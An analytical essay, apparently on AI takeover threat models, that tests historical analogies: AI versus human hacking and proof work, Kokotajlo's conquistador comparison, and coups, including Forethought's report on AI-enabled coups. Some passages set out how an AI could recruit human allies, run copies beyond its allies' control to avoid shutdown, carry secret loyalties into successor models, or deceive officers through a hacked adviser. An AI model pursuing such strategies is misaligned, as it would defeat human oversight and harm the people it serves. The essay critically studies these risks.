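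The copies' shared weaknesses would also help defenders. A trick that fools one copy, or an alarm that detects its methods, has a good chance of working on all of them. Members of a human team share habits too, but the hundred people in one of RAND's OC4 operations come from several professions, so the same trick is unlikely to fool them all.

### Sixty hours against two years

The attack on HAWK provides one of the best-known comparisons between human and AI effort on a single problem. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a way to prove who sent a message, designed to withstand quantum computers. It was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview then cut its key strength in half with about 60 hours of work, for about $100,000. Several copies of the model took part, with occasional guidance from one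 researcher who was not an expert in this branch of cryptography.

The experts' two years are calendar time. They amount to 17,520 hours, nearly 300 times as long as the AI took, but that ratio doesn't measure how much faster the AI worked. *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures*, the notice in which the US standards institute NIST advanced HAWK, reports an 18-month evaluation that also covered at least eight other schemes. It doesn't record how many hours anyone spent trying to break HAWK.

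The AI also started from where the human reviewers had stopped. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), Leo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, says that three or four earlier attacks had come very close. Daan van Gent, who had worked on an attack himself, believes only one modest step was missing. A human reached similar results later the same week. Cryptography Engineering agrees that the attack used well-known tools and no fundamentally new mathematics, but calls the result impressive.

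Cost is a better basis than time for converting human work into AI work. If a cryptographer costs $100 an hour, the $100,000 spent on the AI would pay for 1,000 hours, or half a working year. At that rate, the AI was cheaper only if people would have needed more than 1,000 hours to take the last step, and nobody knows whether they would have.

The evidence about skill is stronger. A non-specialist obtained a frontier research result for an amount a criminal gang could easily afford. A human group would have had to recruit a specialist, and such specialists are scarce.

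The HAWK attack was also easy to confirm, because anybody could run the code against a small version of the scheme. The AES attack is far too slow to run. The AI found it in a week, and two researchers then took nearly a month to convince themselves that it was correct.

### Machine-checked proofs

In formal verification, someone writes a mathematical proof that a program behaves as intended, and a second program checks every step. The standard human example is seL4, a small operating system kernel. Anthropic puts the work of verifying it at 20 person-years. Trustworthy Systems, the group that did the work, counts about 25 for the whole project, including design and much new research and tool development, and thinks it could repeat the job in under 10. So a human workload, too, can fall by more than half once the first team has built the tools.

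In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 software libraries in a project with the company Theorem. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) reports that the proofs total 180 million lines. The seL4 proof has 200,000 lines. At 20 person-years per 200,000 lines, Claude's proofs would represent 18,000 person-years of work.

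That figure is absurd, because the two sets of proofs establish different things. The seL4 proof shows that the kernel always does what its specification requires. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude's proofs show that programs started from 239 test entry points will not crash on inputs under 64 megabytes in a modelled computing environment. Lines of proof are also a poor unit, because a shorter proof of the same fact is usually better.

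Theorem's *lf-lean* compares human and AI effort on a verified translation of all 1,276 statements in a textbook. Theorem estimates that people would have needed 2.75 person-years. AI models completed 97% of the statements unaided. Theorem's staff then spent about two person-days solving six of the hardest statements, which the models had not managed, and the models finished the rest.

Writing proofs is about the most favourable work for AI labour. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that it doesn't matter if a model writes nonsense, because the checker rejects it and the model has to try again. People still have to decide what to prove, and Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, find that the difficulty shifts to this step as proofs become easier to produce. A hacker also gets quick feedback, since a break-in either works or fails, but a failed attempt may raise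 an alarm. Someone trying to win over an army officer gets no such clear feedback and may have only one chance. Speed-ups measured on proofs therefore probably overstate the speed-up on most of what a dangerous AI would have to do.

### Top-hacker-equivalents

*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of AI development, converts in the opposite direction, from an AI's ability to a number of people. Its supplement *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) measures an AI's hacking ability in "top-hacker-equivalents" for a given period, such as a day. This number is the size of the team of top professionals that the AI could replace on 95% of the hacking tasks that would take the team that long, at no greater cost or in no more time.

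The calculation starts from the AI's "hacking horizon", the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, measured by how long a top team of five would need. Dean puts this at 400 hours for the scenario's leading AI in August 2027. That is 2,000 person-hours, the work of 250 hackers in an 8-hour day or 10 hackers in a 200-hour month.

The definition requires 95% success, but the calculation uses a horizon measured at 50%. On METR's software tasks, GPT-5.2's horizon was about one-seventh as long at 80% success as at 50%. If the same factor held for hacking, the 250 hackers would fall to about 35 at 80% success, and to fewer at 95%.

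The unit also treats 250 hackers working for a day as equal to 10 working for a month. Dean recognises that large teams lose something by dividing the work and gain something from specialisation, and assumes that these effects roughly cancel. Given how differently teams of agents did on financial analysis and on planning, these effects may cancel for some kinds of hacking but not for others. In a day, 250 people cannot learn their way around a network as well as 10 people can in a month, when each week builds on the last.

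Dean also used the hacking horizon to express how capable an AI would have to be to take control of the servers it ran on, in a data centre built to resist ordinary state attacks. Ten workshop participants estimated that it would need to complete tasks that would take a top team about 270 days, which Dean rounds to a year, or 3,000 hours. For a team of five, that is 15,000 person-hours, not far above the 10,000 in the 2023 study. Both numbers are guesses, and an AI attacking its own servers would start with the inside access that the SolarWinds attackers had to gain.

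## Small forces that conquered empires

Writers on AI risk use comparisons with hackers to consider how an AI might get into a system, and comparisons with the conquistadors to consider how it might end up ruling a country or the world. The conquistadors were Spanish and Portuguese adventurers who seized territory in the Americas and around the Indian Ocean in the early sixteenth century. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) is the main statement of the conquistador comparison and contains the thought experiment about 500 local warriors.

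He was arguing against a simple model of takeover, which he described in a talk that June, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*. In this model, an AI starts out in a laboratory with very few resources, so it would need godlike intelligence or technology to become stronger than the rest of the world combined. He used the conquistadors as counterexamples because they took over regions far richer and more populous than their own forces.

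### Three conquests

The essay gives these figures:

| Leader | Dates | European force | What he took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés | 1519 to 1521 | About 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons at the landing | The Aztec Empire, with several million people |
| Francisco Pizarro | From 1532; Spanish control complete by 1572 | 168 soldiers | The Inca Empire, which was much larger |
| Afonso de Albuquerque | 1506 to 1513 | Usually about 1,000 men | Strategic ports around the Indian Ocean |

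Cortés and Pizarro each talked his way into an emperor's presence, took him hostage and gave orders through him. Cortés's expedition was illegal, and in 1520 a Spanish force twice the size of his, under Pánfilo de Narváez, landed to arrest him. He defeated it and recruited the survivors. A rebellion then drove him out of the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, with heavy losses, and he took shelter in the city-state of Tlaxcala before returning to besiege the capital. Pizarro arrived just after the Inca emperor Atahualpa won a civil war against his brother. Afonso had the narrower goal of holding the ports through which the region's trade passed.

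Kokotajlo credits all three men with cunning and a modest lead in technology. Pizarro could learn from Cortés's experience, and the Portuguese had spent a century sailing around Africa, conquering ports and building forts.

He draws four lessons. A small force can occasionally conquer large parts of the world quickly even though it has a tiny share of the world's resources, its technology and cunning are only somewhat better than its opponents', it knows little about the place beforehand, and its members are fighting among themselves. He applies each of these to AI. Better software for drones, hacking and propaganda might be enough for an AI to take over, without any new physical technology. An AI that had just escaped from training could learn about the world as it went along. Several AIs might conquer the world while competing fiercely.

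He concludes only that, in mildly favourable circumstances, takeover by a small AI "isn't as implausible" as people sometimes think. In the discussion that followed, he went further and said he was fairly convinced that an AI could take over if it exceeded the best human minds by as much as they exceed average ones. This implies that enough intelligence is sufficient for takeover, which the conquests can support only if skill decided them.

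### Did disease do the work?

Matthew Barnett and several other readers objected that the American empires were brought down by Old World diseases, above all smallpox, to which Europeans had some immunity and Americans had none. Smallpox reached the Incas before Pizarro and killed the emperor Huayna Capac and his heir, setting off the civil war that Pizarro found when he arrived. Barnett cited estimates that the disease killed 60% to 90% of the population within a few years. He also pointed to Africa, where people did have immunity and Europeans conquered little until the late nineteenth century. If he is right, the conquests are mostly evidence about epidemics, and the AI to worry about is one that can engineer an epidemic.

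Kokotajlo had concluded that a force with a small advantage in technology and cunning could take over a region 10,000 times its size, about the ratio of five million people to 500 Spaniards. He replied that if disease had cut the empire's strength by 90%, the ratio would still be 1,000 to 1, which he found almost as striking.

Barnett answered that a society's strength isn't proportional to its population. When 90% of its people have died, its chain of command has collapsed and it has effectively stopped functioning. He could imagine an Inca expedition taking Madrid if 90% of the Spanish had died.

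Another reader gave rough numbers for the disagreement. Kokotajlo was assuming that a society that loses 90% of its people loses about 90% of its power, while Barnett's view implied that it loses 99.9% or more. At 99.9%, the ratio between the two sides drops from 10,000:1 to 10:1, and a well-armed force that beats an opponent ten times as strong is impressive but not a reason to rethink how takeovers work. The same reader suggested surveying societies that had lost 90% of their people, but Kokotajlo suspected that such cases were too rare to settle the question.

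The timing of the epidemics is easier to establish, and in Mexico it supports Kokotajlo's argument. Cortés had already allied with Tlaxcala and taken the emperor hostage when smallpox arrived with the expedition sent to arrest him. It then killed his allies as well as his enemies. Kokotajlo also came to think that the death toll at the time of the conquests was nearer 50%, with later epidemics causing the rest of the deaths. That would make the early epidemics comparable to the Black Death, which he predicted, without having checked, had not let small bands of outsiders take over European states.

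He did test some of his other beliefs. In *Predictions/questions about conquistadors*, he wrote down forecasts before reading a 1,400-page history by the nineteenth-century historian William Prescott. He was 80% confident he would conclude that Cortés would have had more than a 10% chance of success without the disease. After reading the book, he judged the chance to be definitely above 10% and possibly above 50%.

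He was right to write the forecasts down first, but he scored them himself, and Prescott was a poor choice of evidence for this question. *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* (Dyck, 2024) describes the tradition that followed Prescott as one in which brave and resourceful Europeans are the major actors and indigenous people play secondary roles. A reader of such a book will probably conclude that cunning mattered.

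In response to critics, Kokotajlo added the caveat "In times of chaos & disruption, at least" to his conclusion, then withdrew it after reading more history. Withdrawing it is defensible for Mexico, but he should have kept it for Peru. He accepts that disease started the Inca civil war, and the forecast he counted as confirmed was that Pizarro would have done as well against a smaller population *that was also in a civil war*.

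### Afonso and the ports

Kokotajlo also replied that neither plague nor civil war helped Afonso, whose opponents had as much immunity as he did and in several battles had more cannons. Barnett countered that Afonso took trading ports, not civilisations. Kokotajlo didn't see why this mattered, since Afonso was heavily outnumbered and at least one of the ports, Malacca, was a city-state with a much larger population and army than his.

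Seizing a port is a different feat from conquering an empire. A fleet can choose when to attack a port and can supply it by sea, and an inland power may not think the port worth a long war to retake. Afonso also had a large technological lead at sea, where he most needed it. Local shipbuilders used different designs, and few other ships in the region could beat a Portuguese warship. His case shows that a small force can seize valuable choke points without help from disease, but not that it can govern the people inland. Portugal remained one power among many in India and achieved little in China or Japan.

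### How large was the lead in weapons and cunning?

If the Spaniards had an overwhelming advantage in weapons, we can learn little from their conquests about an AI with a slight one. Military historians tend to think the advantage was large, though not because of guns. Pizarro had only about a dozen, according to PBS's *The Conquest of the Incas*, and they were slow to load. His men's steel swords, lances and helmets mattered far more, because Inca clubs seldom killed a man in armour. John Guilmartin's study of the invasion of Peru also emphasises old technologies. Horses, pikes and metal blades had been common in Europe and Asia for centuries, and one military historian who draws on Guilmartin thinks that a Roman legion that reached Peru would have had many of the same advantages.

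After reading Prescott, Kokotajlo ranked horses first, then steel armour, steel weapons and guns, though he thought ships might belong higher. Cortés had a shipbuilder with him, whose small fleet on the lake around Tenochtitlan may have been necessary for victory. But Kokotajlo also points out that many Spaniards gave up metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and nearly as good, and that the Aztecs came close to wiping out the Spaniards several times.

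The evidence that the conquistadors were more cunning than their opponents is mixed. Pizarro interviewed Cortés before he set out, while the Incas had no idea what had happened to the Aztecs, and Atahualpa's retinue walked unarmed into the ambush. In Mexico the gap looks smaller. The Aztecs gathered good intelligence on Cortés from the moment he arrived, and Kokotajlo ended up marking his forecast that the Aztecs would be at a disadvantage in diplomacy as "unclear". Cortés also made serious misjudgements. According to HistoryNet, he underestimated the Aztecs, who had avoided battle only because their ruler ordered it, and overestimated his Totonac allies. His first clash with trained Tlaxcaltec soldiers surprised him.

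Kokotajlo argues that if the conquistadors had no advantage in cunning, his conclusion is even stronger, since they won without it. This follows only if an AI could also have whatever advantage won them the war. If they won because of smallpox or horses, their victory is weaker evidence that a cunning AI could do the same.

Opponents can also remove an advantage in experience. Kokotajlo gives the example of Japan in the 1850s, whose government learned from the Dutch that an American fleet was coming, kept its ruler well away from the visitors, and later modernised without losing its independence. He treats the example cautiously because Japan was also more united. *Some random thoughts about historical colonization conflicts*, an essay that looks at such encounters from the weaker side, compares the Māori with Aboriginal Australians. By the time they fought the British, the Māori had acquired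 firearms through trade and built elaborate fortifications. They lost most of their land, but kept more of it, and more legal standing, than Aboriginal Australians did. An AI that relied on surprise would likewise lose its advantage once people understood what it was doing, and people already watch AI systems far more closely than the Incas watched Spain.

### Was it ever 500 men?

Historians dispute the comparison's premise that the force was small. Carballo (2021), in *Native conquistadors*, calls the story that 500 Spaniards toppled the Aztec Empire a "blatant falsehood". Tlaxcala alone contributed tens of thousands of experienced warriors, along with food, shelter and knowledge of the terrain. Hassig, in *Mexico and the Spanish conquest*, concludes that the war was less a Spanish victory than a victory of Indians over other Indians, which the Spaniards exploited. Matthew Restall, in *Seven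 Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, also denies that small numbers of Spaniards brought down great empires at stunning speed.

The 500 men became famous because the people who told the story had reasons to emphasise them. Most of what Europeans knew about the siege came from Cortés's letters, his soldiers' accounts and a historian who had interviewed him. Discover's *The Fall of the Aztec Empire* quotes Carballo's view that these Spanish men were aggrandising their own story.

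Cortés had between 80,000 and 200,000 allies at the final assault on Tenochtitlan, and they made up roughly 99% of his army. If the empire had five million people, counting the allies lowers the ratio of its population to his army from 10,000 to 1 to between about 25 and 60 to 1. That still compares an army with a whole population. By Kokotajlo's figures, the defenders had between 80,000 and 300,000 warriors, so the two armies were about the same size.

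In Peru, too, Pizarro's men would probably not have survived the siege of Cuzco in 1536 without Andean allies. These numbered fewer than 1,000 at the start and more than 4,000 later. *Conquest of the Incas* (Lakeman, 2025) estimates that the empire's 8 to 10 million people had themselves been ruled by only about 100,000 ethnic Incas. The empire already had officials, tribute and compulsory labour, and in the early years the Spaniards left most of this in place and took over at the top.

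Kokotajlo acknowledges the allies' role. He gives their numbers himself and describes military takeover as "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". A conqueror can start small, win a battle, gain allies and use them in the next battle. But his account still treats the Spaniards as the recruiters. Dyck reports that Restall has come to regret the phrase "native allies", because local leaders often forged the alliances. From the Tlaxcalans' point of view, they had recruited Cortés for a war they had been fighting for decades.

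The figure of 500 is about right for the group that landed and whose side eventually took power, but far too small for the force that won the war. It also leaves out how the Spaniards stayed in power. They broke their treaties with their allies, and Kokotajlo thinks disease may have made this possible by weakening the allies too. Ships also kept bringing more Spaniards. Without those reinforcements, Tlaxcala might have won the war and then been able to expel the Spaniards.

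Whether the conquests were quick depends on when a people counts as conquered. By the essay's own dates, the Spaniards took forty years to complete their control of Peru. Kokotajlo answers that a people is conquered once it has no realistic chance of expelling the invaders, even if the worst consequences come decades later. That is a sensible definition for AI takeover, where the worry is also about losing the last chance to respond, but it is hard to apply to Peru. Several years after Atahualpa's capture had supposedly settled the conquest, Manco Inca, whom the Spaniards had installed as a puppet ruler, escaped, rebelled and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements.

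### Expeditions that failed

Kokotajlo's claim that the conquistadors had few failures for each success doesn't fit his own later guess. When asked at the 2020 talk about conquistadors who failed, he guessed that half a dozen to a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas, found little, and died of starvation or something similar. That would be three to six failures for each of the two great American conquests. He argues that these parties had no empire to conquer, since the Aztecs and Incas had the only two large ones.

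This defence is incomplete, because two expeditions to North America failed with larger forces than Pizarro's. Narváez, who had failed to arrest Cortés, landed in Florida in 1528 and marched inland with about 300 men. Only four of them reached Mexico, eight years later. Hernando de Soto followed in 1539 with about 600 men and more than 200 horses. He had been one of Pizarro's captains at Atahualpa's capture, and he used the same method, seizing local chiefs and making their people supply him. He had more than three times as many men as Pizarro, similar weapons, and better experience than Pizarro had started with. He died on the Mississippi in 1542, and roughly half of his men survived the expedition.

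De Soto had technology and experience but still failed. There was no ruler whose capture would give him a whole country. The Spaniards had similar trouble further south. *Extending Conquest History* (Vergara and Quiroz, 2024) contrasts the central Andes, where most people were already organised to meet the demands of the Inca state, with Chile, where the Mapuche lived in small self-contained towns under chiefs of limited authority. The Mapuche still controlled their territory in 1640, a century after Pizarro. In Yucatan, where Maya noble families each held a small area, the Spaniards made a series of unreliable alliances and never controlled the whole peninsula. The empires may have fallen because they were empires, each with a single ruler to seize and many resentful subjects.

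Other failures are harder to classify. Pedro de Alvarado, a veteran of the war against the Aztecs, took an expedition to Quito in 1534, lost many people to the cold in the Andes, and found that another conquistador had got there first. Almost all of his 700 men went over to his rivals, who paid him to leave. Alvarado failed but Spain did not, and his failure did not help the people of Quito. Similarly, it would be little comfort to humans if one AI failed because another had already taken over.

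Portugal's campaigns in Morocco are the best test of Kokotajlo's explanation of Afonso's success. The Portuguese had fought there since 1415, so they were experienced, and disease gave them no advantage. They lost badly at Tangier in 1437. In 1578 King Sebastian invaded with well over 10,000 men and a deposed sultan as his ally, and Moroccan forces destroyed his army and killed him. An alliance with a local claimant is evidently not enough against an enemy that is strong, united and familiar with the invader's weapons.

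A fair count would need a rule for what counts as an attempt, as it would for any comparators chosen for their success. But even this partial list is enough to reject the claim that failures were few. It does not refute the existence proof, because small groups did start wars that ended with their side ruling empires, though under conditions that de Soto and Sebastian did not find.

### What an AI would need to copy Cortés

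To gain power the way Cortés did, an AI would need human factions that hate or fear one another enough for one of them to accept its help. Whether such factions exist depends more on the world than on the AI, and they usually do, because states, parties and companies all have rivals. Against a more united opponent, the AI would have fewer divisions to exploit, however persuasive it was.

An AI would also need something to offer its allies. Cortés brought horsemen, steel and cannons to a war between closely matched neighbours. An AI might bring hacking, military intelligence or weapons design, while depending on its allies for most physical work. Kokotajlo imagines a conflict in which humans with AI advisers defeat humans without them. In his scenario, the advisers somehow end up as the real rulers, using the people who obey them to put down those who refuse.

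An AI's human allies wouldn't have to trust it or share its goals. Carballo explains that city-states in central Mexico were used to empires that taxed their subjects and otherwise left them alone, so the Tlaxcaltecs expected something quite different from the Spanish rule that followed. They got some of what they wanted, including exemptions from tribute and the right to bear arms. Joining Cortés may well have been their best choice, but it helped bring about colonial rule over the whole region. People could make the same kind of bargain with an AI for equally good reasons.

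*Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors* adds that an AI might look for human allies because it was weak. Cortés struck early, partly to get there before other Spaniards, and the Aztecs could have beaten him. An AI that feared rival AIs might likewise attack before it was sure of winning, and need human help to have a chance. Humans might defeat that first attempt. But even if the Aztecs had beaten Cortés, their prospects would have been poor, since more Europeans were coming.

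The hardest part of Cortés's conquest for an AI to copy would be staying in control after the victory. An AI's allies may own the computers it runs on, so they could shut it down once the war is over, an option the Tlaxcaltecs didn't have with Cortés. To avoid this, the AI would have to run copies on machines its allies didn't control, or make itself so useful that no faction dared to give it up while rival factions still had AIs of their own.

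## Coups and what they required

Coup plotters may need very few people of their own because they use the army that the state already has, whereas Cortés had to gather an army before he could take a capital. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar on how a small group could use AI to seize a state, notes that 60 troops deposed the president of Dahomey in 1967 and that ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana.

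The ten soldiers won because the rest of Ghana's army let them. An AI that copied only what the ten did would be missing most of what made the coup work, so their success is harder to match than it would seem from their number.

### Using the state against its government

The strategist Edward Luttwak published *Coup d'État*, the classic account of how coups work, in 1968. In the revised edition, Luttwak (2016) defines a coup as the infiltration of "a small but critical segment of the state apparatus", which the plotters then use to displace the government from control of the rest.

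This is possible because the armies and ministries of modern states have chains of command, and their members normally carry out an order if it comes from the right source at the right level. Plotters who capture the right offices can therefore direct thousands of people who have never heard of the plot. Guns help plotters persuade people, but Luttwak observes that coups rarely succeed if the plotters use them much.

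In the most advanced countries, officials ask whether an order is proper, which makes a coup very difficult. Luttwak thinks plotters could seize power in Britain but would soon lose it, because the public and the civil service would act to restore a legitimate government, even an unpopular one.

Plotters also have to discuss beforehand who will do what during the coup and who will get which job afterwards, and an informer can overhear them. Governments vulnerable to coups therefore spy on their own armed forces, often with several agencies that also watch each other. They also keep rival armed forces so that no commander has a monopoly of force.

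### Making the army believe it

In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh treats a coup as a coordination game. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* quotes his definition of such games as "situations in which each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing". According to Orbach's *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (2017), Singh rejects two older views, that a coup is a battle, which the more competent side wins, and that it is a violent election, which the more popular side wins.

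Most of the Ghanaian officers Singh interviewed said their political beliefs had little to do with the side they took. They wanted to be on the winning side and didn't want to sacrifice their soldiers for a lost cause.

Suppose a colonel prefers the government to the plotters. To use invented numbers, being on the winning side is worth 3 to him if the government survives and 2 if the coup succeeds, while being on the losing side is worth nothing. If he thinks the coup has a probability p of succeeding, joining it is worth 2p and staying loyal is worth 3(1 − p), so he joins if p is above 60%. He may therefore join a coup he dislikes, and his joining gives the next colonel a reason to do the same.

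The plotters' main task is to raise everyone's estimate of p, so they head for the radio station. Singh argues that they should use the broadcast to announce that they have already won and that everyone important supports them, rather than to justify themselves. These claims may become true if enough officers believe them.

Singh sorts plotters into generals, middle-ranking officers (majors to colonels) and those below (captains, junior officers and enlisted soldiers), and finds that the chance of success rises with rank. He attributes this to the connections and influence that let generals make a coup look like a settled matter. Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021) used slightly different categories in *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy*. They found that between 1950 and 2017, coups by officers who belonged to the political elite succeeded 76.4% of the time (about 146 of 191 attempts),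 while coups by all other officers succeeded 29% of the time (about 83 of 286).

A reviewer in Australian Outlook points out that higher rank may bring more force. This is a fair objection to Singh's explanation, since generals command more troops as well as more respect. But Albrecht and colleagues classified plotters by their place in the government, not by rank alone. They count Gamal Abdel Nasser, a colonel in both of his Egyptian coups, as an outsider in 1952 and an insider in 1954, when he was already a member of the ruling junta. According to another dataset, forty of their elite coups had no general among the plotters. Being close to power therefore seems to matter in itself, although insiders may also choose easier moments to strike.

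The two groups of officers probably differed much less in intelligence than in position, yet one group succeeded more than twice as often.

### How often coups succeed

Coups are one of the few routes to power for which researchers have counted the failures. *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) introduced the standard dataset, which Powell and Thyne still update. They define a coup attempt as an illegal and overt effort by the military or other elites within the state to unseat the sitting executive. An attempt succeeds if the plotters or their agents hold power for at least seven days.

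The seven-day rule excludes some famous small coups. Forethought's list of successes includes the one in Gabon, where 150 soldiers overthrew President Léon M'Ba, but French troops restored him within days.

By this definition, about half of all coup attempts succeed. *Coups and regimes* gives 245 successes in 491 attempts from 1950 to 2024, or 49.9%. The rate varies widely between countries. Plotters succeeded in 9 of 13 attempts in Haiti but in none of 13 in Venezuela. The rate also depends on the dataset. For 1950 to 2017, Albrecht and colleagues report 235 successes in 475 attempts (49%) in Powell and Thyne's data and 210 in 530 (40%) in a rival dataset.

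Counting plots that were never carried out lowers the success rate of coups further. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, which covers 1945 to early 2026, lists 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies. The success rate is 54% without the conspiracies and 41% if they count as failures. Nobody can count the plots that their members abandoned without telling anyone.

Coups have become rarer. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?* puts the number of attempts at around a dozen a year in the 1970s and four or five a year after 2010. Quartz's *Coups d'etat have become less common but more successful* claims that the success rate has risen, while GZERO Media's *Coups ain't what they used to be* disputes this. Neither headline is good evidence of a trend. Four attempts a year provide only 20 cases in five years, and if the underlying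 success rate stayed at 50%, chance alone could easily produce an observed rate anywhere from 30% to 70%.

The rate might also stay near one-half because of how plotters decide when to act, even if governments grow stronger or weaker. Capozza argues in *When Coups Win* that plotters wait until their prospects justify the risk of hanging, so the success rate measures their appetite for risk rather than the strength of regimes. If a plotter wants to win as much as he wants to avoid being hanged, he should move once his chance of success reaches 50%. An AI for which winning would be nine times as good as failing would be bad should move at 10%. We therefore can't infer from the historical rate how often AI coups would succeed, even if everything else were the same.

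Forethought considers heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies the most likely plotters. Of these, only the military officials clearly fit Powell and Thyne's definition of a coup plotter. A head of state who abolishes the legislature has not unseated the executive, and a company's chief executive is normally outside the state. The 50% base rate therefore mostly describes a different kind of attempt.

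### Seoul, Moscow and Ankara

Chun Doo Hwan's rise to power in South Korea shows how much a plotter can gain from the post he holds. The country's army, navy and air force each had their own security agency. The United States pressed South Korea to merge the agencies so that it could respond better to North Korean commando raids, and the new Defense Security Command opened in October 1977. In 1979 its commander was Chun, a two-star general. After President Park Chung Hee's assassination that year, Chun used the command to investigate and condemn the army's chief of staff, and went on to make himself president, although all the three- and four-star officers outranked him.

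An administrative reform had already put three agencies under one commander, so Chun did not have to recruit each one separately. Luttwak believes the coup could not have happened if the agencies had still been separate. That is hard to prove, since Chun might have found allies in the other two, but the merger clearly saved him the work of finding them.

The Soviet hardliners who tried to remove Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991 had far more force than the loyalists around Boris Yeltsin, but they lost within three days. All the high-level officers supported the plotters, according to *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, The Strategy Bridge's review of Singh's book. By Singh's account, neither side could silence the other, and Yeltsin's side spread the story that the plotters were decrepit old generals whose troops were abandoning them in large numbers. The plotters became almost certain that their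 soldiers would disobey, and cancelled their attack on the parliament at the last moment.

The failed Soviet coup of 1991 is the best case for Singh's theory, because generals with an army behind them lost to people who were better at shaping what others believed. It also suggests that an AI could do this well, since Yeltsin's advantage was in information, and he needed no large force of his own to use it. But he was a prominent politician whom people could rally around.

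The 2016 coup attempt in Turkey is harder to explain with Singh's theory. On 15 July, officers acting outside the chain of command sent tanks into the streets. Soldiers took over the state broadcaster TRT, the television channel CNN Turk and the newspaper *Hurriyet*, and the plotters broadcast to the nation, as Singh would have advised. But they did not kill or capture President Recep Tayyip Erdogan, who spoke to the country through an aide's iPhone. Crowds surrounded the tanks, all the major opposition parties denounced the coup, and by the next day it had failed.

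Orbach concludes that a single broadcast can no longer decide a coup's outcome in a country with many channels and social media. Luttwak agrees that the radio station matters less than it did. Neither point refutes the coordination account, because wavering officers also learned from Erdogan's call that the government was still fighting. But the change does mean that plotters, who once only had to seize a building, now have to win an argument in public.

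Turkey's earlier coups fit the pattern of insiders and outsiders. Aslan (2020), in *What makes coups outside the chain of command in Turkey succeed*, counts four attempts that bypassed the chain of command. The 1960 attempt succeeded, and those of 1962, 1963 and 2016 failed. The two coups that followed the chain of command, in 1971 and 1980, both succeeded.

### Replacing the people a coup needs

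In all of these cases the plotters depended on people who could refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that AI would remove this dependence if it surpassed top human experts at skills such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, and could control robots able to replace soldiers. In April 2025 they considered such AI far beyond existing systems but plausible within five to ten years. They describe three ways it would make coups easier.

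The first is open loyalty to one leader. A head of state who is also commander-in-chief could insist that military AIs obey his orders. If developers train the AIs to follow both the law and his orders, without specifying which takes priority, the AIs may carry out an illegal order that human soldiers would have refused.

AIs could also have secret loyalties. The head of an AI company could instruct its research AIs to make the next generation loyal to him. That generation would do the same to its successors, until a military bought systems descended from them. According to the report, such deception was basic and easy to discover in 2025, and inserting it unnoticed into a prominent system would be very difficult. The danger it describes would come when AIs do most of the development work and few humans are left to notice.

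Finally, if a few people had exclusive access to the most capable AIs, they could use them to hack military robots, build weapons in secret, or plan a more traditional coup. The report estimates that by 2030 a company could afford to run millions or even billions of AI workers.

Luttwak's analysis supports much of this argument. He thinks a state is most vulnerable when its apparatus obeys like a machine and safest when officials use their own judgement. Replacing officials with AIs that simply follow instructions would make an advanced state easier to seize. If one person could plan everything with AIs that kept his secrets, there would also be no conversations between plotters for informers to report.

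Automation would also change Singh's game, in which each officer has to guess what the others will do. Copies of one AI that all obey the same person would not have this problem, so nobody would need to persuade them that the coup will win. This would be the largest break with the historical cases, but it requires a military that has already given such systems control of much of its force.

The main uncertainty is how much of the military would have to be automated. The report says that full automation isn't necessary, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when they could keep others from intervening. That is true, but those battalions won because other soldiers stood aside. A few battalions of robots would not necessarily have the same effect on a human army, because soldiers who hesitate to fire on their comrades might not hesitate to fire on machines. The report partly answers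 this by pointing out that plotters could hack the systems or mislead the humans that might oppose them. In one of its scenarios, officers hack an AI adviser that most of the military uses, and it tells everyone at once that the coup has broad support and is already over.

That scenario needs much less automation than a robot army. It would work like Singh's radio broadcast but be more convincing, because each officer would hear the news privately from a source he trusts. One telephone call from the president could still contradict that news, which is the problem that defeated the Turkish plotters.

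Keeping power would be harder than seizing it. The report suggests that a new ruler could defeat strikes and civil disobedience by replacing workers with AIs. That might answer Luttwak's point about Britain, but only if machines could largely run the economy. Plotters who acted before machines could do that would still need civil servants and engineers to come to work.

The report recommends that no single person be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup, and that militaries buy from several independent providers. These safeguards follow the same reasoning as the old practice of keeping rival armed forces to guard against human plotters. South Korea's merger is a warning, because governments will have good practical reasons to put all their AI systems under one command.

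### Whom soldiers will accept

Singh's critics think he leaves out a condition that matters a great deal for AI. Officers may join whichever side looks likely to win, but some claimants can't look likely to win because nobody can imagine the army accepting them.

Orbach's evidence predates 1950, when Singh's data begin. In the July 1944 plot against Hitler, German officers assured their colleagues that the whole army had joined them. Both the plotters and their enemies believed that soldiers would not follow anyone against him while he was alive. Once it was clear that he had survived the bomb, the assurances were no longer credible and the plot collapsed.

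In February 1936, more than a thousand Japanese soldiers under junior officers killed several leaders and occupied much of central Tokyo. The army's senior commanders were divided, and some undecided officers seemed ready to join. Then the emperor ordered the army to put down the rising and threatened to lead the Imperial Guard against it himself. After that, nobody with power could support the rebels, and the whole rising lasted less than four days.

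Beth Rabinowitz makes a related objection in The Strategy Bridge, suggesting that the plotters' ability to send a convincing message may depend on whether people already see the government as illegitimate. She also points to a failed Ghanaian coup of 1967, which Singh uses to show the power of messaging but which, by his own account, ended when loyal middle-ranking officers arrested the plotters.

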